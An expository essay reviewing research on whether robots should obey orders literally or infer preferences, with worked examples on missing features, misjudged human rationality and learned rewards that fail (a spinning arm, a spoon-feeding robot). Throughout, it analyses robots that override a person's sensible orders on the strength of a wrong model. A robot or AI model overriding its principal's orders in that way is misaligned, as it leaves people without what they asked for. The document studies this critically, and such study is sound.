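# Wrong models of people and the world as an argument for literal obedience in robots and AI

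## Orders, inferred preferences and the robot's assumptions

A robot can carry out a person's instructions as given, which is literal compliance, or plain obedience. Or it can treat each instruction as evidence of what the person wants and do whatever best serves that, which is preference inference. Inference is attractive because people misspeak, misjudge distances and press the wrong button, but it works only as well as the robot's model of the person.

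*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of how a robot can infer the wrong preference. A robot arm carrying a cup passes too close to a woman, who pushes it away. The arm's software revises its goals after a push, but those goals include only the cup's distance from the table, not its distance from people. Because her push also happens to change the cup's height, the robot infers that she wants the cup nearer the table and carries it low for the rest of the trip. A robot that yielded to her push without inferring anything from it would at least not have changed the cup's height for the rest of the trip.

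The robot calculated correctly. Of the preferences it could represent, only a preference for a lower cup matched the change it measured.

### The order-giving game

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models the choice between obeying orders and inferring preferences as a game simple enough to prove results about. A person and a robot play many rounds. In each round, the person orders one of the actions possible in that situation, and the robot either takes that action or chooses another. Whatever is good for the person counts as good for the robot, but only she knows what that is. The robot has to learn it from her orders, some of which are bad.

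Every action *a* in a situation *s* has a list of features φ(s, a), which are just numbers, such as the height of a cup above the table or the speed of the arm. The person's preferences are a list of weights θ, one for each feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up gives the reward:

$$R(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

If the weight on tilt is −3, each unit of tilt lowers her reward by three units. The robot builds its reward function from a set of features called its feature space, so it can represent only wishes that can be expressed in those features.

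In the full version of the game, the robot's actions affect later situations. Milli and colleagues do nearly all their analysis on a simpler version, where each situation is independent of what came before. The robot then has no reason to accept a worse result now for a better position later, so its best policy is to take the best action in each round.

The robot also needs some account of how the person's orders relate to her preferences. The usual one is the noisily rational person, who orders better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

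$$P(o \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\phi(s,o)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)}}$$

Here *o* is the order and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 she orders at random, and as β grows without limit she gives only the best order. With β = 0.5, she is about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth two units less. Some papers multiply an action's value by β, while others divide by it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, multiply, as do Bobu and colleagues, and β always has that sense here. Milli and colleagues divide, so a high β in their paper means an erratic person, and the β of 2 in their simulations is equivalent to 0.5 here.

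The formula is older than its use in robotics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on consumer choice, which Rust extended in 1987 to choices made over time. Economists call it the multinomial logit model, and machine learning researchers call it the softmax.

Inverse reinforcement learning runs such a formula backwards, from choices to the reward function that would explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a practical application, a model with 360 million parameters that Google fitted to 110 million trips in Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills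 and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

Two robots matter most in Milli and colleagues' proofs. The posterior-mean robot starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible weights. After each order, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the weights under which that order was likely, then acts on the resulting average weights. The average is enough because reward is a weighted sum, so an action's expected reward equals its reward under the average weights. The maximum-likelihood robot ignores priors and acts on the single set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable, which can take much less computation.

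To compare such robots with an obedient one, the paper uses two quantities. Writing $a_n$ for the robot's action in round *n* and $o_n$ for the order, obedience is the probability that the two coincide, and the autonomy advantage is the expected reward from the robot's own choice minus the expected reward from following the order:

$$\mathcal{O}_n = P(a_n = o_n), \qquad \Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_n,a_n) - R(s_n,o_n)\right]$$

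An obedient robot has Δ = 0 by construction, since it does exactly as well as the person's own decisions. To have a positive Δ, a robot must disobey at least some of the time, and it must pick the right times.

### When the model is right

A made-up case with two actions shows how a robot comes to disobey. The actions differ in one feature, whose weight is either +1 or −1. Action A has the feature at +1 and action B at −1, so one action is worth two units more than the other, but the robot doesn't know which. With β = 0.5, the person orders the better action about 73% of the time. The robot starts out treating the two weights as equally likely. The person orders A five times in a row, then B.

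Each order for A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by about 2.7, and the one order for B divides them by the same amount. After six orders the odds are roughly 55 to 1, so the robot does A and treats her last order as a slip. It expects to gain about 1.9 units by ignoring her, which is a fair estimate if its model is right.

Milli and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. In every round, the posterior-mean robot's expected reward is at least as high as the obedient robot's, so Δ is never negative. The posterior-mean robot chooses the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders it has heard, and following the current order is always one of its options. It therefore disobeys only when it expects another action to earn more, and if its model is correct, that action does earn more on average.

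The theorem holds on average over the population, so some people can still be worse off than they would be with an obedient robot. In the same two-action example, if nine people in ten prefer A and the robot's prior correctly reflects this, the robot does A in the first round whatever the order. Averaged over everybody, that beats obedience by about 0.34 units. The tenth person, who prefers B, is worse off because her orders for B have to outnumber her orders for A by three before the robot will carry one out.

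The second theorem describes the long-run behavior of any robot that acts on an estimate of θ, provided the estimate settles on the true weights. The robot's advantage approaches its largest possible value, the gap between the best action and the order the person actually gives. Its obedience approaches the probability that her order is a best one. (Milli and colleagues assume that the robot follows her order whenever it is tied for best.) The proof relies on the robot taking the best action when its estimate is right, while its loss when the estimate is wrong is bounded and the probability of a wrong estimate shrinks to zero. In the two-action case, the robot ends up following about 73% of orders. It overrides the other 27%, which are mistakes that would each have lost two units, so it gains about 0.54 units a round.

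The robot's eventual advantage is therefore larger when a person gives bad orders, but it takes longer to reach because bad orders are poor evidence of what she wants. Milli and colleagues found both effects when they simulated people with β of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The more erratic the person was, the higher the robot's advantage eventually rose and the more slowly it climbed.

The third theorem shows that the posterior-mean robot, though free to disobey, always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never errs, the robot can rule out any weights under which one of her orders would have been a mistake. Her current order is the best action under all the remaining weights, and so it is also the best under their average. Conversely, if the robot always obeys, its advantage is zero in every round. But by the second theorem its advantage climbs towards the maximum, provided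 the prior gave the true weights some probability, so the maximum must be zero and her orders must always have been the best ones.

These proofs require only that the person sometimes errs and that the robot has heard enough orders. They don't assume that the person is foolish or that the robot is generally clever. The robot's advantage comes from pooling many orders, while the person gives only one in each round.

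Unless the paper notes otherwise, the simulations all use 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 0.5. The program draws the person's ten weights at the start of each episode and the features of every action in each round, all from independent standard normal distributions. With these settings, the average value is about 4.7 units for the best of the ten actions and zero for an action picked at random. Over the 100 rounds that Milli and colleagues plot, the maximum-likelihood robot's advantage is positive and rises towards the maximum, while its obedience falls towards the share of orders that were optimal.

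These simulation runs show how quickly the results predicted by the theorems appear. They are not evidence about real people, because the simulated person gives orders using exactly the formula the robot assumes.

### What the robot takes for granted

All three theorems require the robot's model to be correct. Milli and colleagues call their analysis up to that point naive, and they think a robot's models of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong.

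A robot can start out knowing nothing about a person's preference weights and still do well, because the true weights lie somewhere in the range it considers and every order helps to locate them. But if the robot's model is misspecified, the truth lies outside everything the model allows, so more orders can't lead the robot to the right answer.

Keeping careful track of uncertainty doesn't help either. Suppose that a push on the arm has a probability of one in a thousand under one hypothesis about the person and one in ten thousand under the only other. Both hypotheses explain the push very badly, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other, so a robot that began with even odds ends up 91% sure of the first. The central complaint about existing methods in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy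 and colleagues, 2020) is that the robot works out which of its hypotheses is right without considering that they may all be wrong.

Inverse reinforcement learning has another well-known difficulty that looks similar but does less harm. Several reward functions often fit the same behaviour equally well, and further observation can't distinguish them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard models of behaviour this ambiguity causes no trouble as long as the robot uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it, but they can't guarantee this in a new environment. They are more pessimistic about misspecification. They don't expect anyone to build a model free of error, because a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions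 of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

One source of error is the robot's model of the world's dynamics, meaning what leads to what. The order-giving game avoids this problem by making its rounds independent, but a robot that learns from longer stretches of behaviour has to assume what the person's actions bring about and how heavily she discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in either assumption can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

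The robot can also be wrong about the person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. The robot can be wrong about her beliefs in the same way. If she sends it through a door that she wrongly thinks is open, and it assumes she knows the door is shut, it will have to explain the order by some odd preference. The right inference may also depend on whether she chooses her actions partly to teach the robot something.

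The robot may also have the wrong value of β for her rationality, or noisy rationality may be the wrong model of her errors altogether. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research in which people discount the future hyperbolically and are sensitive to risk, whereas the usual models assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk. A person may also be more careful about some things than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, which can be close to zero for a feature that a demonstrator neglects. Plenty of current work still takes the level of rationality as given. For example, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) assume in their main results that the learner knows it, and leave the case of a wrong value to an appendix.

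The noise in a person's orders has two interpretations. For Milli and colleagues, an order that doesn't maximise reward is a mistake, and the robot helps the person by overriding it. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks what is best for her, and her choices look random only because part of her reward depends on things that she can see and the observer can't. If the economists' version is true, her surprising order for B in the sixth round was not a mistake, and the robot made her worse off by doing A instead. The formula for her choices can be exactly the same under both interpretations, so the robot can't tell from a record of her orders which one is correct. The positive autonomy advantage depends on the first interpretation being at least mostly true.

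The game also assumes that the person knows her own weights, that the weights stay the same from round to round, and that she and the robot have the same goal.

Villin and colleagues still describe rewards that are linear in known features as standard, and they assume such rewards themselves. *Robots That Know What to Ask* makes the same choice, and notes that the features determine which reward functions a robot can learn. A robot can correct a wrong weight by listening to more orders, but this doesn't help with a missing feature, which has no weight to correct. For the arm with the cup, no change in the importance of the table could have expressed "keep away from me".

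## When the robot lacks a feature the person cares about

A missing feature can lead a robot to override a sensible order in two ways. The robot may give the wrong weights to the features it does have, because it uses them to explain the person's choices. Or there may be no weights on those features that would favour her order, in which case the robot won't carry it out however often she repeats it.

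### Crediting the wrong feature

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between routes for a person who cares about the time a route saves and the distance it keeps from her, with true weights of 1 and 3. The robot's feature space contains only the time saved. In each of the first two rounds, the choice is between the usual route, with features (0, 0), and a shortcut that passes close to her, with features (1, −1). The shortcut is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her, so she orders the usual route. In the third round, the choice is between the usual route and a fast route that stays clear of her, with features (1, 0). The fast route is worth 1 to her, so she orders it.

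All three orders are the best available. But a robot that sees only the time has watched her turn down a saving twice and accept one once. With β = 1, its model has her accepting a saving with probability σ(θ) and refusing one with probability σ(−θ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The likelihood of her three orders is then

$$L(\theta) = \sigma(-\theta)^2\,\sigma(\theta)$$

The logarithm of this has slope 1 − 3σ(θ), which is zero when σ(θ) = 1/3, so the weight that makes her orders most probable is θ = −ln 2, or about −0.69. The robot infers that she dislikes saving time, treats her third order as a mistake and takes the usual route. It earns 0, while an obedient robot would have earned 1.

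A robot with both features has the likelihood σ(θ₂ − θ₁)²σ(θ₁). Both factors approach 1 as θ₁ and the gap θ₂ − θ₁ grow, so there is no finite maximum, and Milli and colleagues deal with such cases by capping the length of the weight vector at some large number. Under any cap above about 1.1, θ₁ comes out positive and the robot takes the fast route. (With a very large cap the estimate points in the direction (1, 2), which isn't far from the true (1, 3).)

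| Round | Options | True rewards | Her order | Robot that sees only time | Robot that sees both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) or (0, 0) | −2 or 0 | (0, 0) | obeys | obeys |
| 2 | (1, −1) or (0, 0) | −2 or 0 | (0, 0) | obeys | obeys |
| 3 | (1, 0) or (0, 0) | 1 or 0 | (1, 0) | does (0, 0), loses 1 | obeys |

More orders don't help the robot that sees only time. Suppose the same mixture of rounds continues forever and the person is noisily rational with β = 1, so she refuses the close shortcut 88% of the time and orders the clear one 73% of the time. The robot's estimate then settles at about −0.74, and it refuses both shortcuts. It avoids her mistakes when she orders the close shortcut, but it also refuses every good order for the clear one, so it does about 0.08 units a round worse than obedience. With both features, it would do about 0.25 units a round better than obedience.

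Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It arises here because the time a route saved was correlated with its distance from her, which the robot's model left out. In two rounds out of three, the route that saved time also passed too close to her. When the correlation is strong, the robot's wrong explanation can even fit her behaviour well.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced the same kind of error in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. The robot learns from comparisons instead of orders. It receives pairs of trajectories, each labeled with the better one, and fits a neural network to the labels using much the same formula as for the noisily rational person. When the network could observe everything the true reward depended on, the robot fed the patient successfully 97% of the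 time. When the researchers hid the food from the network, success fell to 4%. The network had put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, which it could still observe, and some weight on a joint angle and parts of the robot's action, neither of which affected the true reward. The robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth and spilled the food.

A robot that couldn't see the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. So the robot could feed someone without seeing the food, and needed to see it only to work out what the labels were rewarding.

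### Orders the robot can never follow

A robot may be unable to follow some orders even if it puts sensible weights on the features it knows. Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if it is the best action under at least one set of weights that the robot can represent. They prove that a robot acting on an estimate of the weights carries out only undominated orders. The robot always does whatever is best under its current estimate, so it never carries out an order that no possible estimate makes best.

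Their example has two features and three actions:

$$\phi(a_1) = (-1,-1), \qquad \phi(a_2) = (0,0), \qquad \phi(a_3) = (1,1)$$

Under weights θ₁ and θ₂, the three actions are worth −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. The third action is best if the weights add up to more than zero, and the first is best if they add up to less. The middle action can at most tie with the others, when the weights add up to exactly zero, and weights estimated from noisy orders will hardly ever do so.

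Each available action can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its features. On a flat sheet, the convex hull of these points is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. In general, if the robot can represent any weights, then, ignoring ties, an order is undominated exactly when its point is a corner of the hull. A point that isn't a corner is a weighted average of other points. Since reward is linear in the features, its reward is the same weighted average of their rewards, so it can't exceed the highest of them. For a corner, there is always a line (or a plane in more dimensions) that touches the hull only at that point. Weights that point straight out from that line make the corner the single best action.

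If the robot has all the right features, it is right to refuse a dominated order, because the order is a mistake. If a feature is missing, the robot can refuse a good order. Leaving out a feature flattens the plot, which can move an action from a corner to the middle. For example, three actions with features (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) form a triangle, so each is a corner. With true weights of 1 and 3, they are worth −1, 3 and 1, and the person should order the second. A robot that lacks the second feature sees three points in a row at −1, 0 and 1. The second action is now in the middle, so the robot will choose one of the ends instead, which is worth at least two units less to the person.

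A missing feature is especially likely to cause trouble when a person wants something moderate. Suppose a robot car can drive at speed 1, 2 or 3 and its only feature is speed. It can't represent a passenger's preference for medium speed, because any positive weight on speed favours 3 and any negative weight favours 1. If she orders 2 every time, the weight that best explains her orders is zero, which the robot interprets as choosing at random. If she is late one day and orders 3, the estimate rises above zero. Each later order for 2 brings it closer to zero but never all the way, so the robot keeps driving at 3 even when she orders 2. Adding the square of the speed as a second feature would fix this. The three speeds become (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and each is the best option under some weights. Weights of 4 and −1, for example, make the medium speed best.

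Adding a feature cannot make an undominated order dominated. The robot can give the new feature a weight of zero, so any order that was best under the old weights is still best.

### How much a missing feature costs

Milli and colleagues simulated this by giving the maximum-likelihood robot between 1 and 20 features while the person's reward depended on 10. They measured its autonomy advantage and its obedience in the first round, after 10 rounds and after 100. When features were missing, the robot was less obedient than it would have been with the right ones, and its advantage could fall below zero, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that did as she told it.

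The geometry explains part of the drop in obedience. When the robot has nine or more features, all ten actions are corners of the hull, so for any order the person might give, some set of weights favours it. With two features, only five or six of the ten actions are corners on average, and with one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values are.

These simulations draw every feature independently, so the missing features aren't correlated with the ones the robot has, except by chance in a small sample. The robot therefore learns its weights in the right proportions, and the missing features only make the person look more erratic than she is. It still does worse than it would by following her orders, because they reflect all ten features and its own choices ignore some of them.

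By a rough calculation from the simulation settings, a robot that knows five of the ten weights perfectly and ignores the other five features would do about as well in the long run as one that follows the person's orders. Both would earn about 3.3 units a round on average. With eight features, the robot would beat obedience by almost one unit a round. With three it would do about 0.8 units worse, and with one about two units worse. By this estimate, a robot can lack several features and still do better than obedience if the person errs as often as she does here. If she erred less often, it could lack fewer. If she never erred, any missing feature that sometimes changed the best action would make the robot worse than obedience.

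The loss in these simulations is limited because the available actions are drawn at random. When the robot picks the action that scores highest on the features it knows, the features it ignores are as likely to be good as bad. In much of the world, though, getting more of one thing means giving up some of another, so a robot that pursues only the features it knows will sacrifice the ones it ignores.

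Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with a number of attributes and a person who always wants more of each. Limited resources determine which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The person gives the robot a reward based on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving the world by that measure forever.

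Their first theorem is that if the world settles down, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the reward, so the world would not have settled.

The second theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete reward will eventually take the person below any given level of utility, however low, if some attribute missing from the reward has a low enough floor. This holds for every incomplete reward that increases with the attributes it mentions, however the robot optimises it. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Zhuang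 and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It tends to hold when each attribute matters less the more of it there is, or gets harder and harder to increase.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the system's reward includes only revenue and engagement, it raises those to about 7.1 each and cuts the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. That is worse than the even split but hardly catastrophic, because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. The losses in the second theorem can be unlimited only when an attribute can fall very far and the system still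 gains something by lowering it further.

The robot in this model pursues the objective it received to the letter and infers nothing, so the result counts against literal compliance with a *goal* as much as against preference inference with missing features. A person who instead orders single actions can stop ordering more revenue once she sees the community suffering. Two of the paper's remedies are consistent with this. In one, the robot must leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, so any gain by its own measure is a real gain, but it's hard to protect many things that nobody has written down. In the other, the person revises the robot's reward at short intervals, each time listing the attributes that matter most at the margin. This provably helps only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast she can react. If the robot may be wasteful, her safest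 course in the worst case is to switch it off at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the paper with others that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises.

### Too many features

The simulated robot did much better with surplus features. Milli and colleagues found that its advantage stayed positive with up to ten irrelevant features, and that it was more obedient than when it had exactly the right ones. They conclude that designers should err towards giving a robot too many features.

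The advantage still climbs to its maximum because the robot can represent the true reward, which puts zero weight on every irrelevant feature, and the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches that reward as orders accumulate. The robot is more obedient because, with many weights to adjust, it can usually find some under which all the orders so far were the best ones, and it then has no reason to treat any of them as a mistake.

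The drawback of that obedience is that a robot that finds a justification for every order doesn't correct any of them. As a rule of thumb, the number of orders a robot needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of weights it has to learn, so a robot with 20 features would need about twice as many orders as a robot with 10. In a game where the person gives orders forever, needing more of them only delays the gains, but a household robot that hears a few corrections a week may never get enough.

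A more serious objection is that the surplus features in the simulation are pure noise, independent of everything the person cares about, whereas irrelevant features in real tasks are often correlated with something the person does care about. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, in which an agent had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. Running to the right always led to the coin in training, so agents could learn to run right rather than to get the coin. An extra feature for "how far right" would have been harmful there, and no amount of the same data would have revealed the problem.

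Tien and colleagues tested the effect of surplus features. In one task, a simulated arm reaches for a target, and the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The network that learned the reward also received the arm's joint angles and rotation speeds as inputs. After training on more than 52,000 comparisons, it picked the better of two unseen trajectories 96.6% of the time. Yet an arm trained on the learned reward reached the target in only 10% of attempts, against 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. Instead, it folded itself up and spun. Fast rotation had coincided with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The arm then earned a huge learned reward by spinning far faster than anything in that data. Removing the irrelevant features improved performance drastically, and performance worsened almost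 in proportion to the number left in.

Removing features didn't fix the feeding task, because the harmful correlation there involved a feature the robot needed. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head.

These experiments differ from the order-giving game in what the robot does with its estimate. In the game, the robot chooses among actions from the same distribution as the ones it learned from, so a small error in a weight does little harm. The spinning arm was free to search for whatever scored highest and ended up in states that the training data didn't cover. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small error can mislead a robot that plans over time. In its main example, an agent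 gets a large reward *M* for reaching a goal but then has to spend a long time in a state that gives no reward. If the learned reward wrongly gives a little credit to a stopover on the way, the agent can average *M*/20 under that learned reward by staying there, which looks better than going on, but its true reward there is −1 a step.

The advice to err towards extra features is sound in the conditions Milli and colleagues studied, but too strong as a general rule. Extra features do little harm when the robot can use its data to distinguish them from the features that matter and stays in situations like those it learned from. Even where those conditions fail, an extra feature is easier to correct than a missing one, because the right data can still reduce its weight to zero. Tien and colleagues suggest that asking people for more comparisons during learning may ease some of the failures they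 found, but they say it remains an open challenge to learn a reward when some relevant features are unobservable.

### Learning the features instead

A robot can use a neural network to learn features from raw observations instead of relying on hand-picked ones. A large network can in principle represent almost any feature of its input, but it may still fail to learn the one that matters. In the third task in Tien and colleagues' study, a robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The true reward required it to touch the right spot, move far enough from the previous point of contact and not press too hard. The network received all the information it needed to learn this, but training failed even with more data, a larger network, no irrelevant inputs and error-free comparisons. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a ready-made feature that indicated whether the robot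 had scratched.

Much recent work keeps an explicit list of features and tries to improve what the robot learns about them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, on the grounds that people keep a feature steady when they are being careful about it. The robot then tells her in plain language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also starts from features that the person's teaching has left unclear, and uses them to choose which comparisons to ask her to make. Both methods help when a feature's weight is uncertain. But *Asking Smarter Questions* assumes that the robot already has a set of candidate features, whether an engineer wrote them, a network learned them or a language model suggested them, so it can't ask about a feature outside that set.

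A person can name a missing feature herself if the robot understands language. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which takes a typed correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and edits the robot's list of features in three steps. A language model first checks whether the existing features cover the complaint and, if they don't, writes code for a new one, such as distance from the laptop. It then looks for the intention behind the correction and may broaden the feature to cover all electronics. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant. The robot learns the features' weights separately, from demonstrations.

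The experiments compare FLEX with a method that only adds features and with one that starts from an exhaustive list and removes whatever the language model labels irrelevant. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. On a simple navigation task where the robot only lacked a feature, adding features scored 1.00 and the exhaustive list 0.95. Where the robot lacked one feature and also had an irrelevant one, those methods scored 0.59 and 0.43, while FLEX scored 1.00. In a longer test with a robot arm, five corrections built on one another while the objects on the table changed. The rival methods got worse as the number of corrections grew, partly because they accumulated spurious features. This is further evidence against adding features and relying on the data to determine which ones matter.

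In these tests FLEX could add the missing feature because the person's complaint pointed to it. But it only had to recover preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from tissues and a bowling ball away from a wineglass. The 12 participants in its user study also worked towards preferences that the researchers had chosen in advance. According to the paper, the language model's common sense breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A person who wants her coffee carried along the far side of the room for personal reasons will have to notice that the robot lacks the relevant feature and then spell it out.

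## When the robot misjudges how rational the person is

A robot can know every feature the person cares about and still misread her orders because it is wrong about how she makes mistakes. It may only overestimate how often she makes them, expecting a mistake in one order out of four when she makes one in ten. It may instead expect the wrong kind of mistake. An impatient person who keeps ordering whatever comes soonest makes the same mistake repeatedly, and no value of the rationality coefficient β describes that.

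A robot that infers preferences does better than an obedient one because it pools many orders, so the person's slips cancel out. They still cancel out if she slips more or less often than the robot expected. But if she keeps making the same mistake, it doesn't cancel out, and the robot learns it as a preference.

### The wrong amount of noise

Milli and colleagues prove that a maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions whatever positive β it assumes. In the formula for the noisily rational person, β and the weights θ appear only multiplied together. Writing η for the product βθ, the log-likelihood of *n* orders is

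$$\ell(\eta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\eta\cdot\phi(s_i,o_i) - \ln\sum_{a} e^{\eta\cdot\phi(s_i,a)}\right]$$

The orders therefore determine a best estimate of η without any help from β, and the robot divides that estimate by the β it assumes to get the weights. If the true value is β₀ and the robot assumes β′, then

$$\hat\theta' = \frac{\hat\eta}{\beta'} = \frac{\beta_0}{\beta'}\,\hat\theta$$

where θ̂ is the estimate it would have made with the right value. The mistake multiplies every weight by the same positive number, so the action with the highest estimated reward stays the same. A robot that assumes a β of 1 when the truth is 0.5 thinks the person's preferences are half as strong as they are, and this changes nothing it does. Its obedience and its autonomy advantage don't change either, so the theorem bears directly on the comparison with an obedient robot.

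Milli and colleagues suggest that this is why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning works well in practice. That popular method is equivalent to their maximum-likelihood robot with β fixed at 1. In simple settings where noisy rationality describes people well enough, designers don't have to find the right level of noise.

The theorem can fail if Milli and colleagues' limit on the length of the weights is too tight. If the weights can have length at most *K*, the robot only considers values of η up to length β′*K*, so underestimating how rational the person is shrinks the range it searches.

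For the delivery robot that sees both time and distance, the true weights are 1 and 3 and the true β is 1. The true weights have a length of about 3.2, which is within the limit of 4. But if the robot assumes a β of 0.25, it would need weights of 4 and 12 to explain the person's orders, and their length is far over the limit. The best fit within the limit gives time saved a negative weight, so the robot refuses the fast route that stays clear of her. Further orders don't correct this. In the long run the robot does about 0.08 units a round worse than obedience, the same as the robot that couldn't see distance.

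Villin and colleagues use the same rescaling, with the same condition that the rescaled weights stay within the learner's limit, but they find that a wrong β causes a loss that no number of demonstrations can remove. Their learner chooses at random, favouring better actions exponentially, as the noisily rational person does, and they score it on reward plus a bonus for randomness. Larger weights make this learner less random, so the size of the weights matters. The bound on its loss grows with (β₀/β′ − 1)², so the bound is four times as large for a learner that assumes half the true β as for one that assumes double. The theorem of Milli and colleagues applies only to robots that always take the action they think best.

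### When the robot also has a prior

Milli and colleagues also prove that the posterior-mean robot lacks this protection. The higher the β it assumes, the more weight it gives an order relative to its prior. For example, suppose that in a single round the robot can either perform an action worth θ to the person or do nothing, which is worth 0. The robot's correct prior gives θ = +1 a probability of 0.8 and θ = −1 a probability of 0.2. The person orders it to do nothing.

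A noisily rational person is e^β times as likely to give that order if θ is −1 as if θ is +1, so the odds that θ is +1 fall from 4 to 4e^(−β). The robot obeys if these odds are below 1, which requires an assumed β above ln 4, or about 1.39. Otherwise it performs the action anyway. (If she orders the action, the order agrees with the prior and the robot always obeys.)

| True β | Assumed β | When she orders it to do nothing | Robot's average reward | Obedient robot's average reward |
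|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | obeys | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | acts anyway | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | acts anyway | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2 | obeys | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The robot that underrates the person's rationality does about 0.08 units worse than an obedient robot, because it dismisses orders it should have trusted. The robot that overrates her rationality misses about 0.07 units it could have gained by overriding her, but it still does as well as an obedient robot.

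The loss from underestimating how rational the person is shrinks as she gives more orders. Suppose the same choice comes up in every round, her β is 2 and the robot assumes 0.5. The robot keeps acting until her orders to do nothing outnumber her other orders by three. In the first two rounds it averages 0.08 units less than an obedient robot, but in the third it averages about 0.05 more. With enough orders, the evidence outweighs any prior that gives some probability to weights near the rescaled ones, so the posterior-mean robot acts like the maximum-likelihood one.

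Overestimating the person's rationality can't make the robot do worse than an obedient one in this example, but it can in others. Suppose θ is +1 with probability 0.3 and −3 with probability 0.7, and her true β is 1. In two rounds she gives contradictory orders, once to act and once to do nothing. With the right β, the robot puts the odds at about 1.9 to 1 in favour of +1. It still does nothing in the second round, because acting would lose three units if θ is −3 and gain only one if θ is +1. A robot that assumes a β of 2 puts the odds at about 18 to 1 and acts. It calculates that such a reliable person would hardly ever make a mistake with three units at stake, so θ is probably +1. Its average reward in the second round is about 0.04 units below an obedient robot's.

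Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the maximum-likelihood robot to the supposedly optimal one. But the maximum-likelihood robot is robust because it ignores the prior, which can also make it do worse. In the example from the table, it always obeys the first order. With a very erratic person whose β is 0.2, it would average about 0.35 units in that round, while a posterior-mean robot with the right β would average 0.6. Which robot is better depends on how good the designer's prior is and how badly she might misjudge β.

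Both robots also assume that a single β covers every order. Suppose the person in the delivery example is careful when a route passes close to her, with a β of 1, but careless about routes that stay clear of her, with a β of 0.2. After many orders, a maximum-likelihood robot that assumes a β of 1 arrives at weights of 0.2 for time and 2.2 for distance. It estimates that distance matters eleven times as much as time, but the true ratio is three. If she then orders a route that saves five units of time but passes one unit too close, the route is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to her, but the robot values it at 1 − 2.2 = −1.2 and refuses. Assuming a different β wouldn't help, because that would multiply both weights by the same factor.

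### Mistakes that repeat

Suppose option A is worth 1 to the person and option B is worth 3, whenever they arrive. B usually takes an hour longer, and she is so impatient that she orders A in nine of the first ten rounds. In the eleventh round, both are available at once, and she orders B. A robot that treats her as noisily rational, with no allowance for impatience, has counted nine orders for A and two for B. It concludes that she prefers A, treats her latest order as a slip and brings A, which leaves her two units worse off than B would have. An obedient robot would have brought B. A robot that knew about her impatience would have brought B in every round and served her better than either of the other two.

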